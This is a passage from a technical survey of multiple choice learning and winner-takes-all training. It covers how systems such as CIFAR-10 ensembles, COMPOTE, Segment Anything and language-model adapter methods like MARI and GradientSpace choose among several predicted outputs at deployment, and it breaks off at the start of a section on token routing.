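A simple fix is to update the best two or three heads on each example instead of only the best one. Guzman-Rivera and colleagues allowed for this in 2012. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for the four networks of the 2015 paper and the five of Lee, Hwang and colleagues.

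| Networks | Training | Average of the networks | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (2015) | Only the best learns | 28.38% | 93.10% |
| Four (2015) | The best two learn | 75.16% | 92.78% |
| Four (2015) | The best three learn | 79.76% | 92.55% |
| Four (2015) | All learn independently | 80.72% | 89.78% |
| Five (2017) | Only the best learns | 39.60% | 95.60% |
| Five (2017) | Confident multiple choice learning | 85.22% | 96.68% |
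| Five (2017) | All learn independently | 84.66% | 89.35% |

Letting a second network learn from each example undoes most of the damage, but it requires an extra update per example and slightly lowers the oracle score. In the 2015 experiments, however, the average only approached that of independently trained networks. It did about one point better when the researchers combined the winner-takes-all loss with the ordinary loss for every network.

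The 2015 paper also reports results for directly training the average of the networks' outputs, which the deployed system uses. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.3% when the networks' raw scores were averaged and to 77.1% when their probabilities were. Training the average gives every network the same error signal, so the networks lose the differences that make averaging useful. Averaging probabilities also made training numerically unstable.

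### Making the losing heads uncertain

Confident multiple choice learning, the method in the sixth row of the table, targets overconfidence directly. It adds a penalty for every head that does not win:

minₖ [ℓ(fₖ(x), y) + β Σⱼ≠ₖ KL(U ‖ fⱼ(x))]

Here U gives every class the same probability, and KL is the divergence introduced in the previous section. The number β sets how strongly the penalty pushes losing heads toward U. In the ship example, head 1 would ideally give each class 25%. The average probability of "ship" would then be 57.5%, and the more confident head would be correct.

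To respond this way, head 1 has to recognize from the photo that it does not show an animal. Its confidence therefore acts as a gate and has the same limits. For experts A and B with random labels and β = 1, the loss is lowest when A assigns 75% probability to 0 and B assigns 75% to 1. Both are then equally confident on every input, so choosing between them by confidence is still random.

On CIFAR-10, the average of five networks trained with the penalty alone had an error of 15.65%, slightly worse than the 15.34% of independently trained networks. The error fell to 14.78% when the networks shared some of their early features and random labels for the losing heads replaced the exact penalty. The method helped more with five larger networks of 20 layers each, where it also let several networks learn from each example. The average of these networks had an error of 8.75%, compared with 10.18%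 for independent training, while the oracle's error was 2.79%.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested selection by confidence. To separate objects from their backgrounds, they used the output of whichever network was least uncertain about its pixel predictions. With five networks, this lowered the error by up to 6.8% relative to independent training. The method requires tuning β, and every network still has to run at deployment.

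### Scoring heads

Another approach, resilient multiple choice learning, keeps the winner-takes-all loss and trains a score for each head that predicts from the input whether that head will win. Training the scores requires the label to determine the winner, but computing them at deployment requires only the input. A deployed system can pick the head with the highest score or weight the heads by their scores.

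The score adds little computation, but like a gate, it can at best give the probability that the head wins given the input. A score trained only on wins also has the same weakness as selection accuracy, because it does not account for how much each wrong choice increases the error.

### Annealed assignment

Annealing is mainly a remedy for collapse. At the start of training every head learns from every example, and the competition becomes stricter over time. If pₖ is the probability that head k gives to the correct answer, its share of the example is

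wₖ = pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

The temperature τ starts high and falls toward zero. Suppose two heads assign the correct answer probabilities of 30% and 20%. At τ = 10, their shares are about 51% and 49%. At τ = 1, they are 60% and 40%, the responsibilities of a mixture with equal gate weights. At τ = 0.1, they are 98% and 2%, which is close to winner-takes-all. Annealing requires updating more heads early in training and tuning the cooling schedule. Since training ends with the same minimum loss, annealing does not by itself make it easier to choose between the heads.

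*COMPOTE* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) applies annealing to product recommendation. The system uses a customer's past Amazon reviews to predict which of about 25,000 products the customer will review next. Each of its three heads scores every product. At deployment, the system ranks products by the highest score each received from any head. Oracle selection instead uses the ranking of the head that gives the correct product the highest score.

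The table reports NDCG@5, which is 100 if the correct product ranks first, less if it ranks second to fifth, and 0 if it ranks lower.

| Product category | Single head, same model size | Compote as deployed | Compote with oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 2.34 | 2.45 | 3.75 |
| Industrial and scientific | 1.71 | 1.92 | 3.52 |
| Video games | 3.78 | 4.01 | 7.78 |

The deployed system's improvement over the single-head model is 6% to 12% of the improvement from oracle selection. This is not exactly the recovered fraction, because the single-head model is not one of Compote's three heads. The researchers also trained two variants with several heads but without annealing. One trained all heads equally on every example, and the other used a learned gate to pick a head. Both collapsed, and their deployed and oracle scores were identical in all three categories, at 3.78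 for video games. A zero gap between deployed and oracle scores can therefore mean that the heads are all the same, not that the selector is good.

The large gap in Compote also doesn't show how much a better selector could gain. The paper treats the gap as evidence that the heads hold complementary information, but its theory offers another explanation. Ideal heads divide the catalog into separate parts, and each head ranks the products in its part by their true probability. The oracle uses the label to find the part that contains the correct product, which removes the competitors in every other part. A product in sixth place overall might come second in its own part, which would raise its score from 0 to 63.

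Castres Saint Martin and colleagues also prove that, with ideal heads, ranking products by their highest score orders them by true probability, except for possible ties between very likely products. Apart from those ties, no method could do better without the label, so the remaining gap would be impossible to close. The trained heads only approximate this ideal. On video games, each head placed about 93% of its probability on products in its own part of the catalog.

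The minimum loss shows the same effect. On the video game data, it was 7.32 with three heads, 7.02 with four and 6.71 with five. Adding back the missing log M gives 8.41, 8.41 and 8.32, so most of the apparent improvement came from giving the oracle more heads to choose from.

Compote also trains a scoring head, but the deployed system does not use it. Training it improved the layers it shares with the other heads. At the best of six settings, this raised the result for industrial and scientific products from 1.82 to 1.91, but two settings did worse than having no scoring head. The scoring head would probably make a poor selector. In theory, the ideal heads divide each customer's likely next products as evenly as possible, so even a perfect scoring head would often give each of the three heads a score of about one third.

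### Training several heads and deploying one

*Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) describes a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles by refining its answer over several rounds. During training, the network attempted each puzzle from four starting states and learned only from the attempt with the lowest loss. After training, it used a single starting state, so it did not have to choose between attempts. It solved 96.9% of a set of hard puzzles, compared with 85.5% for a network trained with one starting state.

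Each training step required four times as much computation, but deployment required no more than before. Longer training may explain part of the improvement, since the paper reports 8,000 training steps for the baseline and 36,000 for the four-state system.

A single attempt is enough here because the four attempts share the same network, so training the winner also improves the others. The CIFAR-10 networks had separate weights, and none was more than 27% accurate alone. Each Sudoku puzzle also has only one solution, so the attempts can't specialize in different valid answers. Each of the four starting states won between 22% and 31% of the puzzles, without specializing much in particular types, and their answers tended to converge after about five rounds. Drawing new random starting states for every attempt worked as well as keeping four fixed ones.

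Some convergence between heads is useful when only one will be deployed. When Dillon penalized similarity between a network's solution paths, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 48.2%.

A good selector still helps when a system can make several attempts. In one test, three separately trained networks each attempted every puzzle in four rotations of the grid, giving twelve attempts per puzzle. Averaging their probabilities solved 91.5% of the puzzles, while taking the first attempt to signal that it had finished solved 97.2%. This signal comes from an output trained to predict whether the current answer is correct, so it works much like a scoring head.

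Dillon estimates that oracle selection could reach at most about 99% accuracy, because 89% of the puzzles that the baseline failed became solvable under at least one of eight relabelings of the digits. This estimate is approximate, since the number of failures in the analysis implies a baseline accuracy of nearly 95%, not 85.5%. A deployed Sudoku system could match the oracle on any set of attempts, because a program can check a finished grid against the rules without knowing the solution, but no such check exists for recommending a customer's next product.

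## Segment Anything: three masks in training, one mask for the user

A click on a photo of a person in a printed shirt could refer to the printed design, the shirt or the whole person. Segmentation software has to turn the click into a mask, which marks the pixels of one object, and nothing in the photo shows which object the user wants. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM, a model from Meta that handles this ambiguity with multiple choice learning. A model with a single output would average the possible masks, so SAM predicts three for each click. Three are usually enough because nested objects rarely go deeper than whole, part and subpart.

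Each training label is an annotated mask of one object, and winner-takes-all training updates only whichever of SAM's three predicted masks is closest to it. If the user gives more than one prompt, such as a second click, little ambiguity remains and the three masks would usually be similar, so SAM instead returns a fourth mask, which it never returns for a single prompt.

### Predicting the overlap

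To choose among the three masks without the annotation, SAM uses a small extra output, the IoU head, to predict each mask's intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that a mask and the annotation share divided by the total area they cover together. Training penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual IoU. By default, the user gets the mask with the highest predicted IoU.

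The head minimizes squared error by predicting the average IoU over all the annotations that could accompany the same photo and click. Picking the highest of three such averages is the best label-free selection on the performance ladder. Suppose all three masks are perfect, and the shirt covers half of the person's area and the design a fifth. The IoU of two nested masks is the smaller area divided by the larger.

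| Mask returned | Person annotated (40% of cases) | Shirt annotated (35%) | Design annotated (25%) | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100% | 50% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Shirt | 50% | 100% | 40% | 65% |
| Design | 20% | 40% | 100% | 47% |

An ideal IoU head picks the shirt, even though annotators mark the person more often. A head trained to predict the winning mask would pick the person and score 2.5 points lower. Oracle selection scores 100%, which is 35 points more than the ideal IoU head, although every mask and every score is perfect.

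SAM's training also includes the selector's mistakes. It simulates a user who corrects a mask by clicking where it differs from the annotation. When SAM outputs three masks, the simulated user corrects the one with the highest predicted IoU, even if another is closer to the annotation. This avoids the mismatch in PostKS, whose reply generator was trained only on sentences chosen using the reply.

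Some uses of SAM don't require choosing one mask. To build their training set, Mintun and colleagues prompted an earlier version of the model with a grid of points on 11 million photos. They kept every mask that had a predicted IoU above 88% and passed further filters, so they could keep both a shirt and the person wearing it. They then trained the released model on the resulting 1.1 billion masks. The IoU head therefore learned how often wholes and parts occur in this collection, and annotators of other datasets may label them in different proportions.

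### The test on 23 datasets

Segment Anything tested SAM on 23 datasets, including paintings, underwater photos and baggage X-rays. The model received one click at the point in the annotated object farthest from its edge. The main baseline was RITM, which returns a single mask and was the strongest of three earlier interactive segmentation models at this task. SAM's most confident mask had a higher average IoU than RITM's mask on 16 datasets, by up to about 47 points. When the researchers instead used the annotation to pick the best of SAM's three masks, SAM scored higher than RITM on all 23.

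The second comparison, which allows SAM three attempts and RITM only one, shows that SAM often produced a better mask than the one it ranked first. But a user who receives only the top-ranked mask would still do better with RITM on seven of the datasets.

In a separate test on photos of people, going from one click to three raised average IoU from about 55% to about 90% for people, and from between 76% and 81% to just over 90% for clothing. Some of this improvement comes from correcting the outline, but extra clicks also help show which object the user means. The one-click score is probably lower for people because a click on a person often lands on clothing.

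### One annotation, several valid masks

The gap between SAM's most confident mask and the oracle's pick comes partly from the annotations. Most segmentation datasets record one object for each click, even when several would be valid. If the click lands on a person's shirt and SAM outlines the shirt cleanly, but the annotator outlined the whole person, the IoU is as low as if SAM had outlined the person badly.

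To measure quality without this problem, Segment Anything also reports ratings from professional annotators, who scored 1,000 masks per model on each of seven datasets from 1 to 10. They saw the photo, the click and one model's mask, and judged whether the mask showed a valid object, had a clean boundary and matched the click. They did not have to guess which object the original annotator had outlined.

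People gave SAM's masks average ratings between 7 and 9, higher than RITM's on all seven datasets. SAM's ratings were higher by roughly 1.8 points on paintings and 1.2 points on aerial images of buildings, even though its IoU was lower than RITM's on both.

The ratings do not measure how much of the oracle's advantage over the deployed selector comes from ambiguity. They also do not penalize a model for departing from a dataset's conventions, such as whether to include the hidden parts of an object. And a valid mask can still be the wrong one for the user, who then has to click again.

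Segment Anything also reports results for a version of SAM trained with a single output. Its masks were rated roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than those of the full model, which selects one of its three masks without the ground truth. Training with three masks therefore improved the mask the user received as well as the oracle score.

The same single-output model did worse than the full model at finding every object in a photo. Its average recall, a measure of how many annotated objects have a matching mask, was 54.9, compared with 59.3 for the full model. The difference was largest for large objects (74.4 against 86.9). To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single-output model a denser grid of clicks, so both models produced roughly 900 to 950 masks per photo. The single-output model also had no IoU score for ranking duplicates, so the researchers ranked its masks at random,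 though their tests suggested this mattered little. Recall requires only that one of all these masks match each object, so this result doesn't measure how well SAM chooses among its three masks.

### How often the highest score is wrong

In *SAMRefiner*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often SAM's highest-scoring mask was the best of the three. They used SAM to improve rough outlines drawn by people or other models, and derived the prompts from those outlines. They then adapted the IoU head by training a few added weights, which left the masks unchanged. The training target was the mask that overlapped most with the rough outline, so this step needed no new annotations.

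| Prompt | Best mask picked: original head | Best mask picked: adapted head | IoU: original head | IoU: adapted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 51.5% | 62.1% | 53.7% | 56.4% |
| Points and rough mask | 43.2% | 72.6% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Points, box and rough mask | 44.1% | 63.8% | 86.9% | 87.1% |

When the prompt combined several cues, the original head was not much better than random picking, which would be right a third of the time. However, with all three cues, each additional correct pick raised the IoU by only about 1 point, presumably because the three masks were nearly the same. With points alone, each one raised the IoU by roughly 25 points.

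The rough outline can also be used to select a mask directly. Picking the mask that overlapped most with it worked better than the original IoU head when the prompt was only points or only a box. It worked poorly when the prompt combined several cues, probably because SAM's masks were then better than the outline. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) similarly picks the mask that best fits a rough annotation of the object. In one of its examples, this avoids SAM's highest-scoring mask, which shows only part of a person. Both methods select better because they use information that a single click does not provide.

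### Ambiguous phrases in SAM 3

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to short phrases. Given "yellow school bus", SAM 3 finds every such bus in a photo or video. Phrases can be ambiguous too. A "mouse" may be an animal or a computer device, and a "mirror" may be annotated with or without its frame. If the training annotations are split evenly between two readings, the model learns to output both with 50% confidence, and the user gets conflicting masks that sometimes overlap.

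SAM 3 addresses this with an ambiguity head trained on top of the frozen model. Its two experts each rescore the objects the model has found without redrawing them. Winner-takes-all training lets each expert specialize in one interpretation. Using more than three experts made training harder because of collapse. A classifier then learns to predict which expert had the lower loss and chooses between them at deployment. Like the head that picked the person in the shirt example, this classifier predicts the winner without accounting for how bad a wrong choice would be.

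The ambiguity head reduced overlapping instances by 15%. The output became more consistent, but this doesn't show that the classifier chose the right reading. If each expert follows a single reading, choosing between them at random would also reduce overlaps, even though half the choices might be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to measure the classifier's selection accuracy on new annotated photos and compare its results with those of the best fixed choice.

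Carion and colleagues also changed how they score ambiguous cases. For one part of their benchmark, three people annotated each phrase independently, and they score the model's output against whichever annotation it matches best. They call this "oracle" accuracy, but the model gives only one output, whereas the 2023 oracle compared three masks with a single annotation. The new score therefore measures accuracy that a deployed system can achieve, and it reduces the penalty for choosing a different valid reading.

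For tracking objects in video, SAM 3 still predicts three masks and returns the most confident one. Its training penalizes the absolute error of the predicted IoU instead of the squared error, so the ideal prediction is the median IoU, not the average. In the shirt example, the median is 50% for both the person and the shirt, so the score could not separate them. On a benchmark of 37 datasets, SAM 3 scored 66.1% with one click, and its predecessor, SAM 2.1, scored 66.4%. With five clicks, SAM 3 scored 85.1% and SAM 2.1 scored 84.3%.

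The gap is also large when the prompt is a phrase. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested SAM 3 on eight datasets with class names as prompts. The model's default output had an average IoU of 52.3%. An oracle that could make one change to this output, using masks the model had already computed, scored 19.8 points higher. A small selector trained on the model's outputs reached 61.7%. On average across the datasets, it recovered 49.4% of the gap, so a good part of the gap was learnable. The selectors were trained on labeled images from each dataset, and some of the gain may come from learning that dataset's annotation habits. But several selectors also improved results on datasets they had not trained on.

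The selector adds a mask only when the mask's score exceeds the default's by a set margin. It kept the default for 77% of prompts, and on every dataset fewer than 1% of its changes made the result worse. Removing the margin raised the average gain from 9.4 to 10.4 points, but 15.5% of changes then made the result worse.

### The oracle as a reference score

Researchers still use both ways of choosing a mask. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) takes SAM's most confident mask when the model returns three. *Testing the Segment Anything Model on radiology data* (2023) uses the annotation to pick masks. It calls this "a very generous evaluation" but justifies it by noting that a user could look at the results and select the best one. This is reasonable if a doctor sees all the masks, but not if an automated system has to act on one.

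In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) use an oracle to distinguish errors caused by poor candidates from those caused by poor selection. Their task is to mark the regions that explain why a photo has a given composition, such as "diagonal" or "horizontal". SAM 2.1 proposes a set of regions for each photo, and the oracle uses the reference mask to choose up to three and join them. This gives the oracle more freedom than choosing among the three masks from one click.

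The oracle reached a Dice score of 0.672, where Dice is an overlap measure related to IoU that runs from 0 to 1. A selector that compared the regions with a typical mask for each composition reached 0.415, so suitable regions were often available but the selector failed to find them. A network trained to draw the regions itself also did better than the selector, reaching 0.664. A human expert scored 0.867 against the combined judgment of two others, which shows that scores above the oracle's are possible on the task as a whole.

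Experts can choose opposite masks for good reasons. To explain a "horizontal" composition, one expert may mark the sky and another the ground. In 51% of the "horizontal" photos, Dadras and colleagues had to invert at least one expert's mask to align it with the others before combining them. The combined reference still shows only one side of the horizon, so a model that marks the other side loses points for a choice some experts also made.

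## Language-model adapters: assigned by loss, chosen by confidence

A low-rank adapter is a small trainable addition to a neural network whose original weights stay fixed. The standard kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. Adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 therefore means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Adapters are small enough that developers can train several for one language model and switch between them. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) presents MARI, a system of this kind meant to make a model more truthful, less biased and more likely to refuse harmful requests. Like SAM, MARI uses winner-takes-all training. It then selects the adapter whose output is most certain, without a trained selector like SAM's, which predicts how good each mask is.

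### How MARI edits a model

MARI's adapters change the model's hidden state instead of its weights. The hidden state h is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. At one layer and one token, such as the last token of the prompt, adapter k replaces h with

h + γUₖ(Vₖᵀh + bₖ)

Vₖ compresses the hidden state to a few numbers, bₖ shifts them, Uₖ turns them into a direction of change, and γ sets the strength of the edit. The remaining layers then process the edited state as usual.

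Many earlier methods applied the same edit to every input. To test that approach, Yu and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and compared the model's internal activations for the wrong and right answers. The size and direction of the difference varied widely between questions, so the team trained several adapters instead of one.

Training assigns each example by the adapters' loss on the correct answer, with a penalty for unequal use to help prevent collapse. At deployment, MARI computes the entropy of each adapter's predictions,

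H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

and uses the adapter with the lowest value. For a multiple-choice question, pⱼ is the probability of option j. For free text, each adapter writes the first few tokens, and MARI averages the entropy of its next-token predictions.

This selector needs no training, but every adapter has to process the prompt before one can answer. When the researchers ran the adapters in a single batch, responses took about twice as long as the unedited model's. That was close to the time for ReFT, an earlier method with a single adapter.

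### When low entropy misleads

Entropy equals an adapter's expected loss only if its probabilities are right. If option j is correct with probability qⱼ and the adapter assigns it probability pⱼ, the expected loss is −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ. The entropy formula replaces qⱼ with pⱼ.

Suppose that for some type of question, the second of two options is correct 70% of the time. Adapter 1 gives the first option a probability of 95%, and adapter 2 gives the second option 60%. Their entropies are 0.29 and 0.97 bits, so MARI would use adapter 1 and be right 30% of the time. Adapter 2 would be right 70% of the time, and its expected loss is 0.91 bits, compared with 3.05 for adapter 1.

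Winner-takes-all training doesn't prevent overconfidence. For example, the animal head confidently called a ship a cat. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph note in *Ensemble of low-rank adapters for large language model fine-tuning* that fine-tuning can also cause overconfidence without competition.

Yu and colleagues argue that the entropies are comparable because all adapters share the same frozen model, output layer and temperature. Sharing these puts the entropies on a common scale but doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Overconfidence may be milder here than in heads trained from scratch, since each adapter only modifies a model that can already answer many of the questions.

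### Deciding whether to edit at all

An edit that corrects a misconception can also spoil an answer that was already right. MARI therefore has an "energy gate", which determines whether to edit the hidden state. Unlike the gate in a mixture of experts, it does not choose between adapters.

The energy gate uses a separate small adapter, the probe. MARI runs the prompt through the model once without an edit and once with a weak edit from the probe, then measures how far the edit moves the hidden state at each later layer. The median of these distances is the energy. If the energy reaches a threshold, MARI picks an adapter and edits the state. Otherwise, it leaves the model unedited.

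To set the threshold, Yu and colleagues marked each input in a small control set as suitable or unsuitable for editing, based on the result of an edit. They then chose a value meant to reject a fraction ρ of the unsuitable inputs, typically 90%.

The main text and the appendix give different rules for setting the threshold. The main text uses the (1 − ρ)-quantile of the unsuitable inputs' energies. With ρ = 0.9, only 10% of these inputs fall below the threshold, so the gate would let through 90% of them instead of rejecting 90%. The appendix uses the ρ-quantile, which rejects 90%.

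The experiments also fit the appendix's rule. When the researchers raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to the intended edits, rose from 74.5% to 77.4%, the same as the unedited model's. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 65.8% to 64.8%. A higher ρ therefore seems to have made the gate stricter, whereas the main text's rule would have made it more permissive.

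### A bound on the cost of misselection

The paper gives an upper limit on the loss from choosing adapters by entropy. Let R_oracle be the average loss with oracle selection, R_entropy the average loss with the entropy selector, and η the misselection rate. Every loss must lie between 0 and a maximum L. By the exact misselection formula, R_entropy − R_oracle equals η times the average loss that a misselection adds. That average can't exceed L, so

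R_entropy ≤ R_oracle + Lη

If R_single is the average loss from using one adapter for every input, entropy selection is guaranteed to do better when

R_single − R_oracle > Lη

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the oracle's loss is 0.10, the single adapter's is 0.25, L is 1 and the selector picks the wrong adapter 30% of the time. The bound is then 0.40, which is too high to establish that selection helps. But if a misselection adds only 0.2 to the loss on average, the actual loss is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, well below the single adapter's. At this misselection rate, entropy selection has a lower loss than the single adapter whenever a misselection adds less than 0.5 on average. If that average is unknown, the misselection rate would have to be below 15% to guarantee a lower loss.

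The condition also compares MARI with the best of its jointly trained adapters (R_single in the proof), not with an adapter trained alone on all the data. Winner-takes-all training can make each component poor by itself, as it did for the CIFAR-10 networks, so MARI could satisfy the condition and still do worse than an ordinary adapter.

The bound also doesn't apply directly to the training loss, the negative log probability of the correct answer, because that loss has no maximum. It does apply, with L = 1, if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

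Yu and colleagues estimate selection accuracy on the test sets of TruthfulQA and BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. At least 81.74% of the time, the entropy selector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose an adapter that answered correctly. This estimate defines the best adapter by correctness, not by the loss that determined the assignments in training.

The deployed selector's accuracy on these tests is therefore at most about 18 points below the oracle's. This bound doesn't show how good the selector is, because a random choice would do equally well on questions that all the adapters get right or all get wrong. The paper reports neither the random selector's agreement nor the oracle's accuracy, so the recovered fraction is unknown.

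### Results and ablations

MARI improved truthfulness on all six models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the unedited models chose a true answer for 27–44% of questions, compared with 50–60% with ReFT and 62–82% with MARI. On BBQ, the models scored 75–88% with MARI, compared with 33–74% unedited. Refusals of harmful requests rose by only 1.5 to 3.2 points. Scores on general knowledge and science questions stayed within 0.7 points of the unedited models' scores.

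The ablations removed either the energy gate or all but one adapter. MMLU, in the table below, is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Test | Unedited | One adapter | Several adapters, no energy gate | Full MARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 45.8% | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 65.9% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 39.8% | 52.3% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
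| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | TruthfulQA | 44.0% | 55.6% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | 83.5% | 83.9% | 76.2% | 84.2% |

Without the energy gate, MMLU accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points and TruthfulQA accuracy rose by up to 3.6 points. The gate probably blocks some helpful edits, but this does much less harm than editing everything.

Using several adapters instead of one added 16 to 26 points on TruthfulQA. The ablation doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing well among them, since several adapters also have more trainable parameters than one. To find out, the researchers would need to keep the trained adapters and replace entropy selection in turn with a random choice, a fixed choice and the oracle, much as in the walking-robot experiment.

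The gains from adding adapters leveled off after a few, and adding more sometimes reduced accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to each adapter receiving too little training. For TruthfulQA, there were only 100 training questions to split among the adapters.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

MARI's assignments emerge from competition between adapters. Developers can instead group the examples first and train one adapter on each group. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar et al., 2025) groups examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would change the model's weights. Training a model on examples with opposing gradients can make it worse at both.

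The method first trains one adapter on 5% of the data so that the gradients become meaningful. It then computes a gradient for each example, clusters the examples whose gradients point in similar directions, and trains a separate copy of the adapter on each cluster. The gradients depend on the correct answers, which aren't available for a new question, so a small router learns to predict the cluster from the input alone.

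The router reached 99.4% accuracy, apparently measured by agreement with the clusters. So once the input is known, the answer adds very little information about the cluster, which means that I(Z; Y ∣ X) from the section on mixtures of experts is close to zero. This is plausible because the clusters' most characteristic words suggest that one contains computer code, another finance and a third children's stories. Even a simple router that compared the input with each cluster's average text embedding was right 95.1% of the time.

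In the same paper, embedding similarity hardly predicted gradient similarity for 500 pairs of sentences. That result and the 99.4% can both hold, because telling stories from code is much easier than predicting how two short sentences will affect a model. The 99.4% also doesn't show that the router picks the best adapter, because an adapter trained on a different cluster might answer a particular question better.

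ELREA, the system in *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), avoids the mismatch between training and deployment by computing gradients only from the user's instruction, even when the training data includes the answer. At deployment, it can compute the same kind of gradient for a new instruction and compare it with each cluster's average gradient. Assignment and selection therefore use the same information, as they did for the Flickr photos grouped by image features.

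ELREA runs all its adapters, including a base adapter trained on all the data, rather than picking one. It sums their scores for each possible next token, giving more weight to adapters whose clusters have gradients similar to the input's.

Sridharan and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama-2-7B. In the table, the mixed data covers finance, creative writing, code and mathematics, and MATH contains competition problems.

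| Method | Mixed data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter for all data | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| Random groups, router picks one adapter | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Groups by input similarity, router picks one adapter | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
| ELREA, weighted sum of all adapters | 56.2% | 52.4% | 41.8% |
| GradientSpace, router picks one adapter | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

GradientSpace concludes that one well-chosen adapter is better than an ensemble. Its comparison with ELREA doesn't isolate the effect of using a single adapter, because the two systems also compute different gradients. GradientSpace uses the answers and keeps the gradients at full size, while ELREA uses only the instructions and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. GradientSpace is clearly faster, as its router took 3.9 milliseconds per input and selection by gradient took about 2,089.

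### How much an ensemble depends on selection

Random groups were 4 to 12 points worse than a single adapter in the table, as expected, since each adapter was trained on only part of the data and the router had no pattern to learn. But in Li and colleagues' own tests, random groups did almost as well as gradient-based ones. On a collection of math problems, the small model Gemma-2b scored 18.61% with a single rank-8 adapter, 20.41% with ELREA and 20.30% when ELREA's groups were random. Weighting all the clusters' adapters equally gave 20.16%.

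Most of ELREA's gain in this test therefore came from combining several adapters rather than from matching them to the input. Random groups did little harm because every adapter started from one already trained on all the data and the system never relied on a single adapter. Selection mattered more at rank 64, where random groups gave about half of the full system's 0.94-point gain. On the larger Gemma2-9b, the full system gained less than half a point at either rank.

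Accuracy also improved as ELREA used more of its adapters for each input. Combining adapters lowers the risk from a bad choice, but every adapter must then run for every token of the answer. MARI runs all its adapters only until it picks one.

### Adapters without a selector for each input

Some systems return an answer from every adapter and leave the choice to the user or a later program. *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling* (Letzelter, Malard and colleagues, 2025) uses winner-takes-all training for image captioning, audio captioning and translation. The losing adapters also receive a small share of each update to prevent collapse. The system returns one caption per adapter, and the quality scores count only the best one.

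On a set of images containing text, this system scored 0.955 on SPIDEr, a measure of caption quality, and the best competing method scored 0.926, each with three captions. The comparison is fair, but both scores apply only if someone picks the best caption.

One of their experiments shows why picking the right adapter can be impossible. They translated half of an image dataset's captions into French, kept all the prompts in English and trained two adapters. On the test set, one adapter had the lower loss on about 89% of the French captions and the other on about 97% of the English ones. Neither the image nor the prompt shows which language the reference caption uses, so a selector can't do better than guessing. Low entropy would only indicate which adapter is more certain of its wording. A user could solve the problem by naming the language in the prompt.

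*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Five adapters each attempt a problem, and training aims for at least one correct answer. On Sudoku, five attempts by a single adapter produced at least one correct answer for 74.2% of puzzles, compared with 80.3% for one attempt by each of five adapters. Only one adapter was correct on 44.0% of the puzzles, and all five were correct on 6.0%. Choosing the right adapter therefore matters much more here than choosing the right model did in the student dropout study, where several models were usually right. When only one attempt was allowed, the system trained with a single adapter was more accurate on most of the four tasks.

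Another option is to train several adapters and keep only one. *ComLoRA* (Huang, Ko and colleagues, 2025) trains a selector alongside the adapters, uses it to find the adapter with the highest total score on validation data, then discards the selector and the other adapters. The deployed model needs no more resources to run than one with an ordinary adapter.

This works best if the adapters are nearly interchangeable. On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, the chosen adapter averaged 86.6% and the other three between 85.6% and 86.4%. All four had learned from every example, unlike in winner-takes-all training. The adapters may still fail on different questions despite their similar averages, in which case oracle selection could do better.

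An ordinary adapter of the same rank averaged 66.8%, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of competition. A smaller ordinary adapter scored 73.0%, which suggests that the baseline trained poorly, and a much larger one scored 84.9%. The four-adapter system scored 83.5% in another experiment in the paper with the same number of adapters and the same rank. The difference between the system's two scores is larger than the difference between any two of its adapters.

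## Token routing in transformers: training choices that depend on later tokens

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Many large models contain sparse expert layers, which hold many experts but run only a few for each token. This lets a model have far more weights without more computation per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token. The gate, called a router in this field, scores every expert for each token.

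There are two common ways to turn the scores into a choice. In token-choice routing, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts. Popular experts then tend to get too many tokens while others learn little, so developers add a penalty for uneven use or adjust the scores. In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the k tokens that score highest for it in a sequence or batch. All experts get equal work, and a token can get several experts or none, so the model can use more computation on some tokens than on others. However, a language model generates text one token at a time, so during generation the experts cannot compare a token with later ones.

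### How a later token changes an earlier choice

Suppose an expert takes the top two of six tokens. The table shows its scores for two sentences that differ only in the last word.

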